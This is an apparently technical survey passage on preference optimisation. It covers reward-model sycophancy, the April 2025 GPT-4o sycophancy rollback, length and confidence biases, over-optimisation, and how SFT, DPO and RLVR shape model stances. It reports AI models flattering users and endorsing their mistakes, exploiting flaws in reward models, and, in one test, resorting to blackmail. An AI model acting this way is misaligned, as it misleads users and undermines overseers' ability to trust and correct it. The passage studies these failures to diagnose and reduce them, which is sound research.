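average of log[Pr(endorsement wins) / Pr(correction wins)] > 0

The average covers pairs that set an endorsing response against a correcting one. Endorsement can win most of these comparisons and still become rarer under weak optimisation. If nine in ten endorsing responses beat any correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, endorsement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds is about −0.09, so weak optimisation makes endorsement slightly rarer. Strong optimisation makes it more common, because it favours the nine better responses and the bad one hardly matters. A developer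 who knows only the overall win rate therefore cannot tell whether training will make endorsement more or less common.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour responses that agree with the user. They took factual questions and added either a mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. The supportive responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

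They then applied *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes N responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where support had scored higher and fell on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT starting point.

The same kind of reward score was used to sort the prompts and select the responses, so the best-of-N result is close to what the setup would produce by construction, although different models wrote the two sets of responses. The instructions may also have changed the tone of the answers, and some of the gap could reflect higher scores for encouraging language. The correction scored higher on most prompts, but the overall effect of training depends on the size of the gaps as well as how many are positive.

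Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief:

λ = max(0, β × log(m₁/m₀))

In the worked example, λ is 0.20, which exactly cancels the gap. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty gives the policy closest to the ordinary optimum among those no more sycophantic than the reference model. The penalty leaves the reference model's own sycophancy in place. It also requires a detector that can recognise endorsement, and a policy in training may learn to endorse beliefs in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

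### Length and formatting

A preference for length is the best-known unintended lesson. Singhal and colleagues (2024), cited in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), found correlations between length and the labels in preference datasets. Several developers have since curated their data to remove this preference, and some have overcorrected.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured the effect of length on school mathematics problems. They compared a wrong solution of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, and then with a padded version of the correct one of about 477 words. Padding should not affect which solution a reward model prefers. An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually picked the correct solution once it was longer. In contrast, padding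 made several newer reward models more likely to prefer the wrong solution.

Chatbot Arena users still strongly prefer responses with visible structure. Movva and colleagues estimate that headings, lists and bold type raise a response's win rate there by 19 percentage points after controlling for length. The two responses differ in this formatting in 45% of pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether reward models exaggerate such preferences. They had GPT-4o rewrite responses to amplify one feature at a time, collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature, and compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models. The reward models scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time. In a sample of their training data, when only one response in a pair was structured, it was the preferred one 65.5% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable,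 because the responses in training pairs also differ in other ways. People also mostly chose the more structured versions in the test, so this preference is not simply an error in the reward models.

The reward models erred more clearly on jargon and vagueness, disagreeing with the human majority in more than half of the pairs for each. In the training sample, when only one response in a pair used jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time, so the reward model may have turned a weak pattern in the labels into a strong one. Averaged over all five features in the study, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

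### Confidence and agreement

Human labels often, but not always, favour confident answers. Movva and colleagues report that expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowers a response's win rate by 14 points in Anthropic's data. Reddit users also favour definite answers. PRISM's participants, however, preferred neutrality to definite opinions, probably because many of their questions were about contested values.

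Reward models favour confident wording even in wrong answers. Fein and colleagues began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five of their reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it had this hedge. Adding the hedge to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Training on such rewards encourages a policy to sound certain whether or not it is right.

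Shapira and colleagues report an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Bharadwaj and colleagues found less of this in their human judges, who chose the more sycophantic version of a response only about half the time. Three AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. In the earlier calculation, a 50% preference gives a gap of zero, while an 80% preference would raise a 10% rate of agreement to 31% even at β = 1. However, the sycophantic versions contained lavish praise, and people may be more receptive to subtler agreement.

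Fein and colleagues tested reward models on questions that each could answer correctly without help, and added a suggested answer from the user:

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | nearly 100% |

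The first column should be zero, because the reward model gave the right answer its highest score when the user suggested nothing. The Skywork model based on Llama led the RewardBench 2 ranking of reward models at the time, yet favoured the user's mistake in almost a third of cases. Fein and colleagues did not measure how much of this bias a policy learns from the reward models.

Written principles do not reliably prevent a reward model from favouring sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the model Gemma labelled pairs of responses guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model that adds up weighted scores for named behaviours, and sycophancy still received a positive weight. Because the weights are visible, a developer can change them or require in advance that no undesirable behaviour receives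 a positive weight.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It also changed how memory was handled and how fresh the data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable responses.

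Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

1. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.
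2. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm.
3. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user metrics look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce updates in more detail. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

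OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the thumbs ratings, so its account does not show how much they contributed. These ratings also differ from preference pairs because each applies to a single response. The episode still shows why testing a model on the same kind of approval that trained it is a weak safeguard. If users reward agreement during training, they are likely to reward it during testing too.

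The people who rated these responses had also written the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes rewards more sycophantic than using independent labellers would, because people who share a prompt's mistaken belief are more likely to favour a response that endorses it. The human judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, who showed little preference for flattery, were reading other people's questions. Both observations fit the conjecture, but a proper test would have the prompt writers and other people rate the same pairs.

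### When the score rises and quality falls

The sycophancy calculation assumed a perfectly accurate reward model. Real reward models also make errors, and optimisation seeks out the responses that they overrate. *Over-optimisation* occurs when the learned score keeps rising while real quality falls. A made-up prompt with three possible responses shows how this can happen:

| Response | Reference probability | Learned score | True quality |
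|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Strange | 1% | 2 | −3 |

The reward model is right about 99% of what the reference model writes. Under the closed-form optimum, the averages change as follows:

| Policy | Probability of the strange response | Average learned score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| β = 1 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.23 |
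| β = 0.5 | 19% | 0.91 | −0.06 |
| β = 0.25 | 72% | 1.70 | −1.89 |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly shifts probability towards good responses. Stronger optimisation favours responses that the learned score wrongly rates highly. The learned score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect when this starts to happen.

Direct methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they can still over-optimise because their implicit reward also comes from a limited set of pairs and can be wrong about responses outside it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation with the direct methods DPO, IPO and SLiC, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and with different limits on how far the model could move from the reference model. According to Barla and colleagues, a model's answers can become worse than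 they were before DPO training even while the DPO loss improves.

### Penalising length

The simplest remedy for a length bias is to subtract a penalty for each token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using one of the Skywork reward models. They compared no penalty with two strengths of penalty, running each four times. The table compares the runs without a penalty with those at the highest setting:

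| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

With the length penalty, answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not clearly change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. A length penalty discourages hedges because they add words, and reward models already favour confident answers.

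The effect of a length penalty on sycophancy is hard to predict. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of Gemini models, found that longer responses tended to be more sycophantic, with a correlation of 0.18 overall and up to 0.55 within one category of prompts. But Lamparth and colleagues looked at posts from a Reddit forum whose writers the community had judged to be at fault, and found that responses siding with the writer were about 125 characters shorter. The same penalty could therefore discourage sycophancy on some prompts and encourage it on others.

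Standard tests of a reward model can miss such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published calibration method, which removes the overall trend between length and score, to five reward models on AlpacaEval prompts. The average size of the overall correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but among responses to the same prompt, the four newer models then gave higher scores to shorter ones. The correlation within a prompt is the one that affects training, because a policy chooses between responses to one prompt.

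They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response in the set. This is because the outcome depends on what the trained policy writes, which depends partly on the reference model. They recommend running best-of-N selection or a short training run from at least two reference models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together. None of the 30 published remedies they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

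Fein and colleagues' method finds the direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long versions of a correct answer from short ones, and removes it. When the corrected reward models were used to pick the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Similar corrections reduced the penalty on hedging. The method failed for agreement because it could not reduce support for users' mistakes without side effects such as less support for users who were right.

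### Balancing the pairs

Developers can also add training pairs in which the rejected response has the unwanted feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs where neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and left the chosen response unchanged. Fine-tuning the reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, lowered their average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The models' scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

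The correction reduced disagreement with human choices by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. Disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure. Before the correction, the reward models had chosen sycophantic versions less often than people did and structured versions about as often, so training them to penalise these features moved them further from human choices. This is a loss for structure, but a developer might accept it for sycophancy, where matching human choices is not the aim.

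### Pessimism and a stronger tie to the reference model

Pessimistic objectives address over-optimisation by giving less weight to rewards that the data does not support well. One version adds an imitation term to the DPO loss, and another, χPO, changes the penalty for leaving the reference model. Both guarantee that the learned policy will do nearly as well as any policy the data covers well, but Barla and colleagues point out that these guarantees require some knowledge of how the paired responses were distributed. Their method combines policies trained on separate parts of the data and needs no such knowledge, but it takes longer to generate an answer when the policies disagree.

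In the made-up example, pessimism would help if the policies disagreed about the strange response, but it would do little about the 55% preference for agreement. Every part of the dataset would contain that preference, so all the policies would learn it, and more data would make them more certain of it.

A larger β limits both problems, but it also limits how much the model learns of what the labels are intended to teach. Suppose that a useful quality wins 75% of otherwise equal comparisons and starts at a rate of 10%. At β = 0.1, the ideal optimum raises the useful quality to almost 100% and agreement to 45%. At β = 1, it raises agreement to only 12%, but the useful quality to only 25%. A larger β also doesn't suppress every unintended lesson. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with selected preference pairs, it made the hidden trait stronger.

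## What preference optimisation changes compared with other training stages

A finished model may take a side on immigration, give in when a user objects, or recommend Firefox over Chrome. Running the same test on the model after each training stage shows when the behaviour changed, but not always where it came from. A later stage may only bring out a tendency that the base model already had, and SFT examples often come from models that have already been through preference optimisation.

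### Stances on contested topics

Bhatia and colleagues tracked a model's opinions throughout post-training, using 550 questions from PRISM's prompts on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. At regular intervals, the model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers averaged these probabilities to measure the model's stance on each topic. Two of them checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%.

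The researchers ran SFT on four base models, Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion), using two datasets. WildChat is a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca is a set of instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated.

The models' stances changed early in SFT and moved towards those in the data. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first 9% of training steps. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach instruction-following, so these changes in stance were unintended.

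Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table shows how UltraFeedback changed the average probability of each stance:

| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
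| Immigration | Oppose | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Action on climate change | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Action on climate change | Oppose | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

They describe these changes as minimal, which understates some of them. SimPO raised support for immigration slightly more than SFT on Alpaca had. On climate action, DPO moved 0.10 from neutral to opposed. Still, no shift in the table is as large as the 0.38 shift from WildChat.

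They propose a low *value gap* as the explanation. In most pairs from both preference datasets, the chosen and rejected responses take nearly the same stance and differ mainly in style, such as tone or length. Such pairs provide little training signal for changing the stances the model expresses.

### When the paired responses disagree

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a wide value gap. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They trained models with the supportive responses as the chosen ones, then repeated the training with the labels reversed. These are the changes in the probability of the chosen stance for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat:

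| Topic | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Action on climate change | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Action on climate change | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

With these pairs, DPO changed the model's stance on immigration more than SFT had. The shifts on standard data were therefore small because of the data, not because of a limit of preference optimisation.

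The differences between algorithms are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its penalty for leaving the reference model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. But they also gave DPO a learning rate (the setting for the size of each update) 20 times that of PPO or SimPO, which could explain much of the difference. PPO was also not always stable, since after SFT on Alpaca it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and to climate action by 0.42. The paper gives identical figures for the Llama and Qwen models in this case, so one set is probably a copying error.

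They also conclude that DPO strengthens stances the SFT model already leans towards and only partly reverses the others. The Llama results only weakly support this, since DPO moved the model about as far in either direction. The results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fit better, since DPO moved it 0.56 towards supporting immigration and only 0.16 towards opposing it.

### Why the starting point matters more to DPO

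In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the stages using the same opinions in each. They chose survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently, and varied the share of training examples that matched each group's answers. SFT on these mixtures produced eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic.

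A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought every version back to an even split, while DPO on a balanced mixture left each version close to where it had started. DPO moved an extreme version back to the middle only when the mixture contained a clear majority of opposing answers.

This difference comes from the training objectives. The policy that best fits SFT data reproduces the mixture of answers in that data, regardless of the model's earlier probabilities. The best DPO policy only adjusts the reference model's odds, so if two answers win equally often against each other, their odds don't change. Suppose the reference model favours one answer by 99 to 1 and β is 0.1. The best DPO policy gives the two answers equal probability only if the other answer wins about 61% of comparisons.

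Further training with GRPO also preserved much of the starting preference. For some versions, none of the mixtures restored an even split. Opinions that a model learns in an initial SFT stage therefore tend to survive unless later data consistently favours opposing ones.

### Safety behaviour in Gemini

Google found a similar pattern in a much larger model family. For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an informal research update from 2026, the company's interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. They ran SFT on these with Gemini's own data and compared the results with the production models. The tests covered:

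- moral dilemmas
- unsafe answers to harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless ones
- cheating on a programming task
- behaviour on 50,000 real user prompts

The SFT-only models and the production models scored similarly. The team concludes that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour, but warns against extending this conclusion to other model families.

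Readers of the update raised two good objections. The comparison includes no scores for the models before SFT, so it cannot separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. Gemini's later safety training may also be weak, in which case a developer with a stronger method could see a larger effect. The update does not report how much of the later training used preference data.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a follow-up also published in 2026 by the same Google DeepMind team, complicates the idea that SFT is the source. The team trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on answers from different teachers to 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data. When trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model often expressed doubt that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. It mostly did neither when trained on the original OLMo answers to the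 same prompts.

SFT can therefore pass on traits that a teacher model acquired in its own reinforcement learning or preference training. The WildChat dataset is a likely example. In a sample of its neutral conversations, 62% resembled refusals. Bhatia and colleagues trace this to GPT-3.5, which wrote the responses and which OpenAI had trained on human preferences.

### Behaviour that changes during DPO

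Other habits change mainly at the preference stage. In the experiments from the section on AI judges, DPO raised OLMo 3 7B's sycophantic agreement rate from 12% to 32% and shifted three open models' brand choices by 11 to 24 points. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice that neglects the user's goal, reports an improvement. On one type of problem, OLMo 2 7B gave such advice 52.3% of the time both before and after SFT, but only 13.8% after DPO.

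These findings contradict the broad claim that SFT determines a model's values and preference training merely refines them, but they are compatible with Bhatia and colleagues' measurements for three reasons.

The effect of preference optimisation on a behaviour depends first on how the paired responses differ, so the same stage can raise the behaviour, lower it or leave it alone. UltraFeedback's paired responses rarely differ in their stance on abortion or immigration, while half of OLMo 3's pairs come from two teachers that differ greatly in sycophancy. In tests by Blank and colleagues, Tülu 3's judged pairs slightly reduced sycophancy.

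Second, researchers describe the size of a change differently. Bhatia and colleagues call a rise of 0.27 in the probability of a stance minimal, while Parikh treats a rise of 24 percentage points in the probability of a brand as the main result. The two increases are closer in size than these conclusions suggest, although the measures are not equivalent because one covers free-form answers and the other a choice from a short list.

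Third, the studies used different baselines. Bhatia and colleagues measured the effect of SFT on a base model that had not yet learned to answer questions, so a large change was to be expected. The sycophancy study began with the SFT model, so its figures don't measure how much SFT had already contributed. Putting the 550 opinion questions to every published stage of OLMo 3 would remove the differences in data and baseline and show whether stances and sycophancy change at different stages in the same model.

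*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked quirks that Tülu 3 had picked up from its SFT data. DPO and RLVR strengthened some quirks and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. The researchers found no simple way to predict which would become stronger or weaker.

### Where variety is lost

Post-trained models give more uniform answers than base models do, and two studies from 2026 locate the loss at different stages. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks:

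| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct model's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, and it raised variety from 38% of the base level to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. Two related teachers wrote the Think model's SFT answers, while the Instruct model learned from a wider range of sources. DPO then removed more than a third of the Instruct model's remaining variety, but little from the Think model, which had little left. The data explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing two finished pipelines that also differ in other ways, not from an experiment that changed only the number of teachers.

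Losing variety is not always bad, because wrong answers are often varied. On a test of precise instruction-following, 83% of the loss remained when the researchers counted only correct answers. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, less than 10% remained, so nearly all of that loss came from eliminating mistakes. For stories, an AI judge preferred the final models to the base model more than 97% of the time, although variety had fallen by 63%. RL-Zero kept its variety but was less accurate, scoring 50% to 61% on GSM8K against 93% for the Think model.

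Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, sampled 50 responses from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The responses were already very similar after SFT; DPO and RLVR made them only slightly more similar. The requests with the most uniform responses after SFT were largely the same as those at the end of training.

They then tested whether this sameness came from pretraining. They fine-tuned the base model of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics they would test. The model still used certain metaphors repeatedly, such as time as a river. Adding one example of a metaphor the model already used often for a topic raised that metaphor's share sharply, to between 48% and 92% of responses. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had almost no effect, and the comparison became common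 only after they added five to seven copies.

Prompting could produce the same favourites without fine-tuning. When the text began with "Sure! Happy to help", the base model compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors. With a plain prompt, it compared time to a wider range of things, including rubber bands and worms.

Both studies find a large loss of variety by the end of SFT, and they differ mainly over how much more DPO removes. Fortier and colleagues used prompts already known to produce uniform answers, which left little variety for DPO to remove. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, DPO had the largest effect on summaries and on reasoning about code, which the 100 requests were not designed to cover.

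They disagree more about the remedy. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing SFT answers from more teachers, while Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied SFT data would help much. The metaphor experiments covered only five topics and changed a handful of examples, so they are weak evidence that a much broader change of sources wouldn't help.

### What RLVR adds

RLVR mostly improves skills that a program can check. Ettinger and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps on two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think model, one trained with SFT and DPO and the other with SFT alone. The DPO version averaged 74.1 over ten benchmarks, compared with 71.9 for the other, and scored higher on eight of them. In this recipe, DPO helped even though its pairs were built to improve reasoning, which RLVR also trains.

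RLVR affects factual reliability too. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested the training stages of OLMo 3 7B Instruct and found that DPO increased the number of supported claims and the number of refusals. RLVR then raised the share of claims that were supported.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards largely leaves other habits unchanged, including the sycophancy and the shift in brand probabilities that OLMo 3 acquired during DPO. This makes sense if the reward depends only on whether an answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct, because a model can earn it without changing how it responds to objections or which shoes it recommends. But OLMo 3's final stage also included chat prompts with AI-judged responses, so its effects do not all come from verifiable rewards.

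### Whether preference optimisation is the core

These results do not support treating preference optimisation as the main source of a model's values, although it is a common stage in open pipelines. SFT set most of the stances in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, and Gemini's safety scores hardly depended on the later stages. A developer who audits only the preference data could therefore miss opinions the model learned from an instruction dataset chosen for other reasons.

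The preference stage can do harm even though standard pairs barely move political stances. Pairs from the same pipeline can more than double sycophantic agreement, and RLVR will not necessarily undo the increase. Preference optimisation also has an indirect influence that does not show up in comparisons between stages. When a preference-trained teacher writes the SFT examples for the next model, any habits it passes on will appear to come from SFT.

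## Inspecting and correcting a preference dataset

A person reading OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs at one a minute would need more than 4,000 hours, and would still miss many unintended lessons because each pair can look reasonable on its own. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to summarise a dataset automatically and to trace a model's behaviour back to particular pairs.

### Extracting preferences without a list of suspects

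A developer who suspects a preference for length or flattery can simply measure it. Movva and colleagues wanted a method that would also find preferences nobody had thought to look for. It has five steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers that summarise its meaning. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's leaves a summary of how the two differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder reduces this difference to 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A positive value means that response A shows the feature more, and a negative value that response B does.
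3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the responses, such as an emphasis on sustainability. It writes five candidate descriptions, each from a different sample of pairs.
4. A smaller model uses each description to judge which response shows the feature more in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description whose verdicts correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant.
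5. The logistic regression given in the section on prompts estimates how each remaining feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a list of numbers, most of which must be zero. Because it can use only a few numbers for each input, each number tends to capture a single recognisable pattern.

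The first four steps find the dataset's measurable preferences, and only the regression uses the labels. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features had a description that passed the test. That average fell to 4.9 when Movva and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation in data.

To check how much the features capture, the researchers used them to predict the labels in five datasets. The features' predictions had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data and 0.5 for guessing. The features also matched about 60% of labellers' written explanations. Three outside machine learning researchers rated 41 of 47 predictive features as helpful for understanding the data.

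Results varied widely between datasets. On Chatbot Arena the features did almost as well as the reward model (0.700 against 0.716), but on Anthropic's data they did far worse (0.587 against 0.789). Part of the gap may come from ignoring the prompt. When the researchers let the effect of a response's embedding depend on the prompt, the AUC on Anthropic's data rose from 0.647 to 0.674, although the average over all datasets hardly changed. They also removed mathematics and coding questions beforehand, because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. The method would therefore probably miss a batch of wrong solutions marked as better.

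### Principles that reproduce the labels

A simpler approach is to ask a language model why one response won. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses constitutional AI by starting from the labels and looking for principles that would produce them.

A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite response. The algorithm groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, and has a model apply each rule to every pair. It ranks the rules by how many labels they get right minus how many they get wrong, and keeps the top few as a constitution. Another model then tries to reproduce the labels of unseen pairs using only the constitution.

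In that last test, a model's choices may match the labels because its preferences already resemble the labellers', whatever the constitution contains. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every label in a human-labelled dataset. GPT-4o's choices matched only 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution, and 66% with a constitution derived from 65 pairs.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking the ten strongest features from each on five datasets. After controlling for length, 43 of the 50 features from their own method significantly predicted the labels, against 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The principles tended to be broad, such as answering the question with specifics, and missed Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers. But 21 of the principles remained significant when the researchers put both sets into one regression, so each method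 had found something the other had not. On a dataset about safety, more principles than features were significant, by 8 to 4.

Findeis and colleagues point out that several constitutions can explain the same labels equally well. An undesirable principle is still worth investigating if it fits the data.

### Reversing the labels that look wrong

Movva and colleagues used their features to repair Arena's data. They ranked the pairs by the feature that separates refusals from compliance and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs with the largest values. They then trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the edited data and tested it on RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25% on safety questions.

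With the original labels, the reward model scored 8.9% on safety, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After 1,000 label swaps, it scored 46.2%. Its scores on other abilities, including mathematics and instruction-following, changed by no more than the margin of error.

This is a large improvement from a small change, but the corrected reward model still picked the wrong answer more than half the time. The test also doesn't directly measure how a finished assistant would behave, because nobody trained a policy against the corrected reward model. Such a policy might learn to produce unsafe answers that the reward model still overrates.

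Someone also has to decide which labels are wrong. The autoencoder found a consistent preference, and the researchers judged it harmful. That judgement is easy to defend for dangerous requests, but harder to defend for the voters' dislike of responses that avoid sexual content. Reversing votes is also hard to justify if the voters were meant to represent the public rather than apply the developer's standards.

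The same decision affects published rankings, because Arena uses its votes to rank models. After the swaps, the Arena ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by 112.

### Filtering with a reward model

Djuhera and colleagues examined five open DPO datasets: the Tülu 3 mixture, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, a general collection called ORPO and a set of coding pairs. They used Llama 3.3 70B to label every prompt by task, difficulty and quality, and a separate reward model to score both responses in each pair.

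In four of the five datasets, the reward model agreed with the label on only 70% to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher on the coding pairs, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot. Djuhera and colleagues treat the disagreements as a sign of faulty labels. Some of the labels surely are faulty, but human labellers often disagree with one another, so a disagreement does not show whether the label or the reward model is wrong.

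They built a new mixture, UltraMix, in three stages. The first kept pairs with a good or excellent prompt that was not very easy, and with a higher reward for the chosen response than for the rejected one. It also removed duplicates and pairs whose chosen response had a low reward. The resulting 170,000 pairs did slightly better than Tülu 3 on average but worse on coding and precise instruction-following. The researchers then added 17,000 more mathematics and coding pairs, and finally 3,000 requests for information or reasoning, some with less polished prompts. The table gives averages over 14 benchmarks for two models:

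| Preference data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| UltraFeedback | About 60,000 | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| Tülu 3 | About 270,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first stage | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, second stage | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| UltraMix, final | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The final mixture also gave the best average score on six other models, with 30% fewer pairs than Tülu 3. Strict filtering contributed little to the gain on Llama. Most of it came from restoring pairs for tasks where the filter had removed many.

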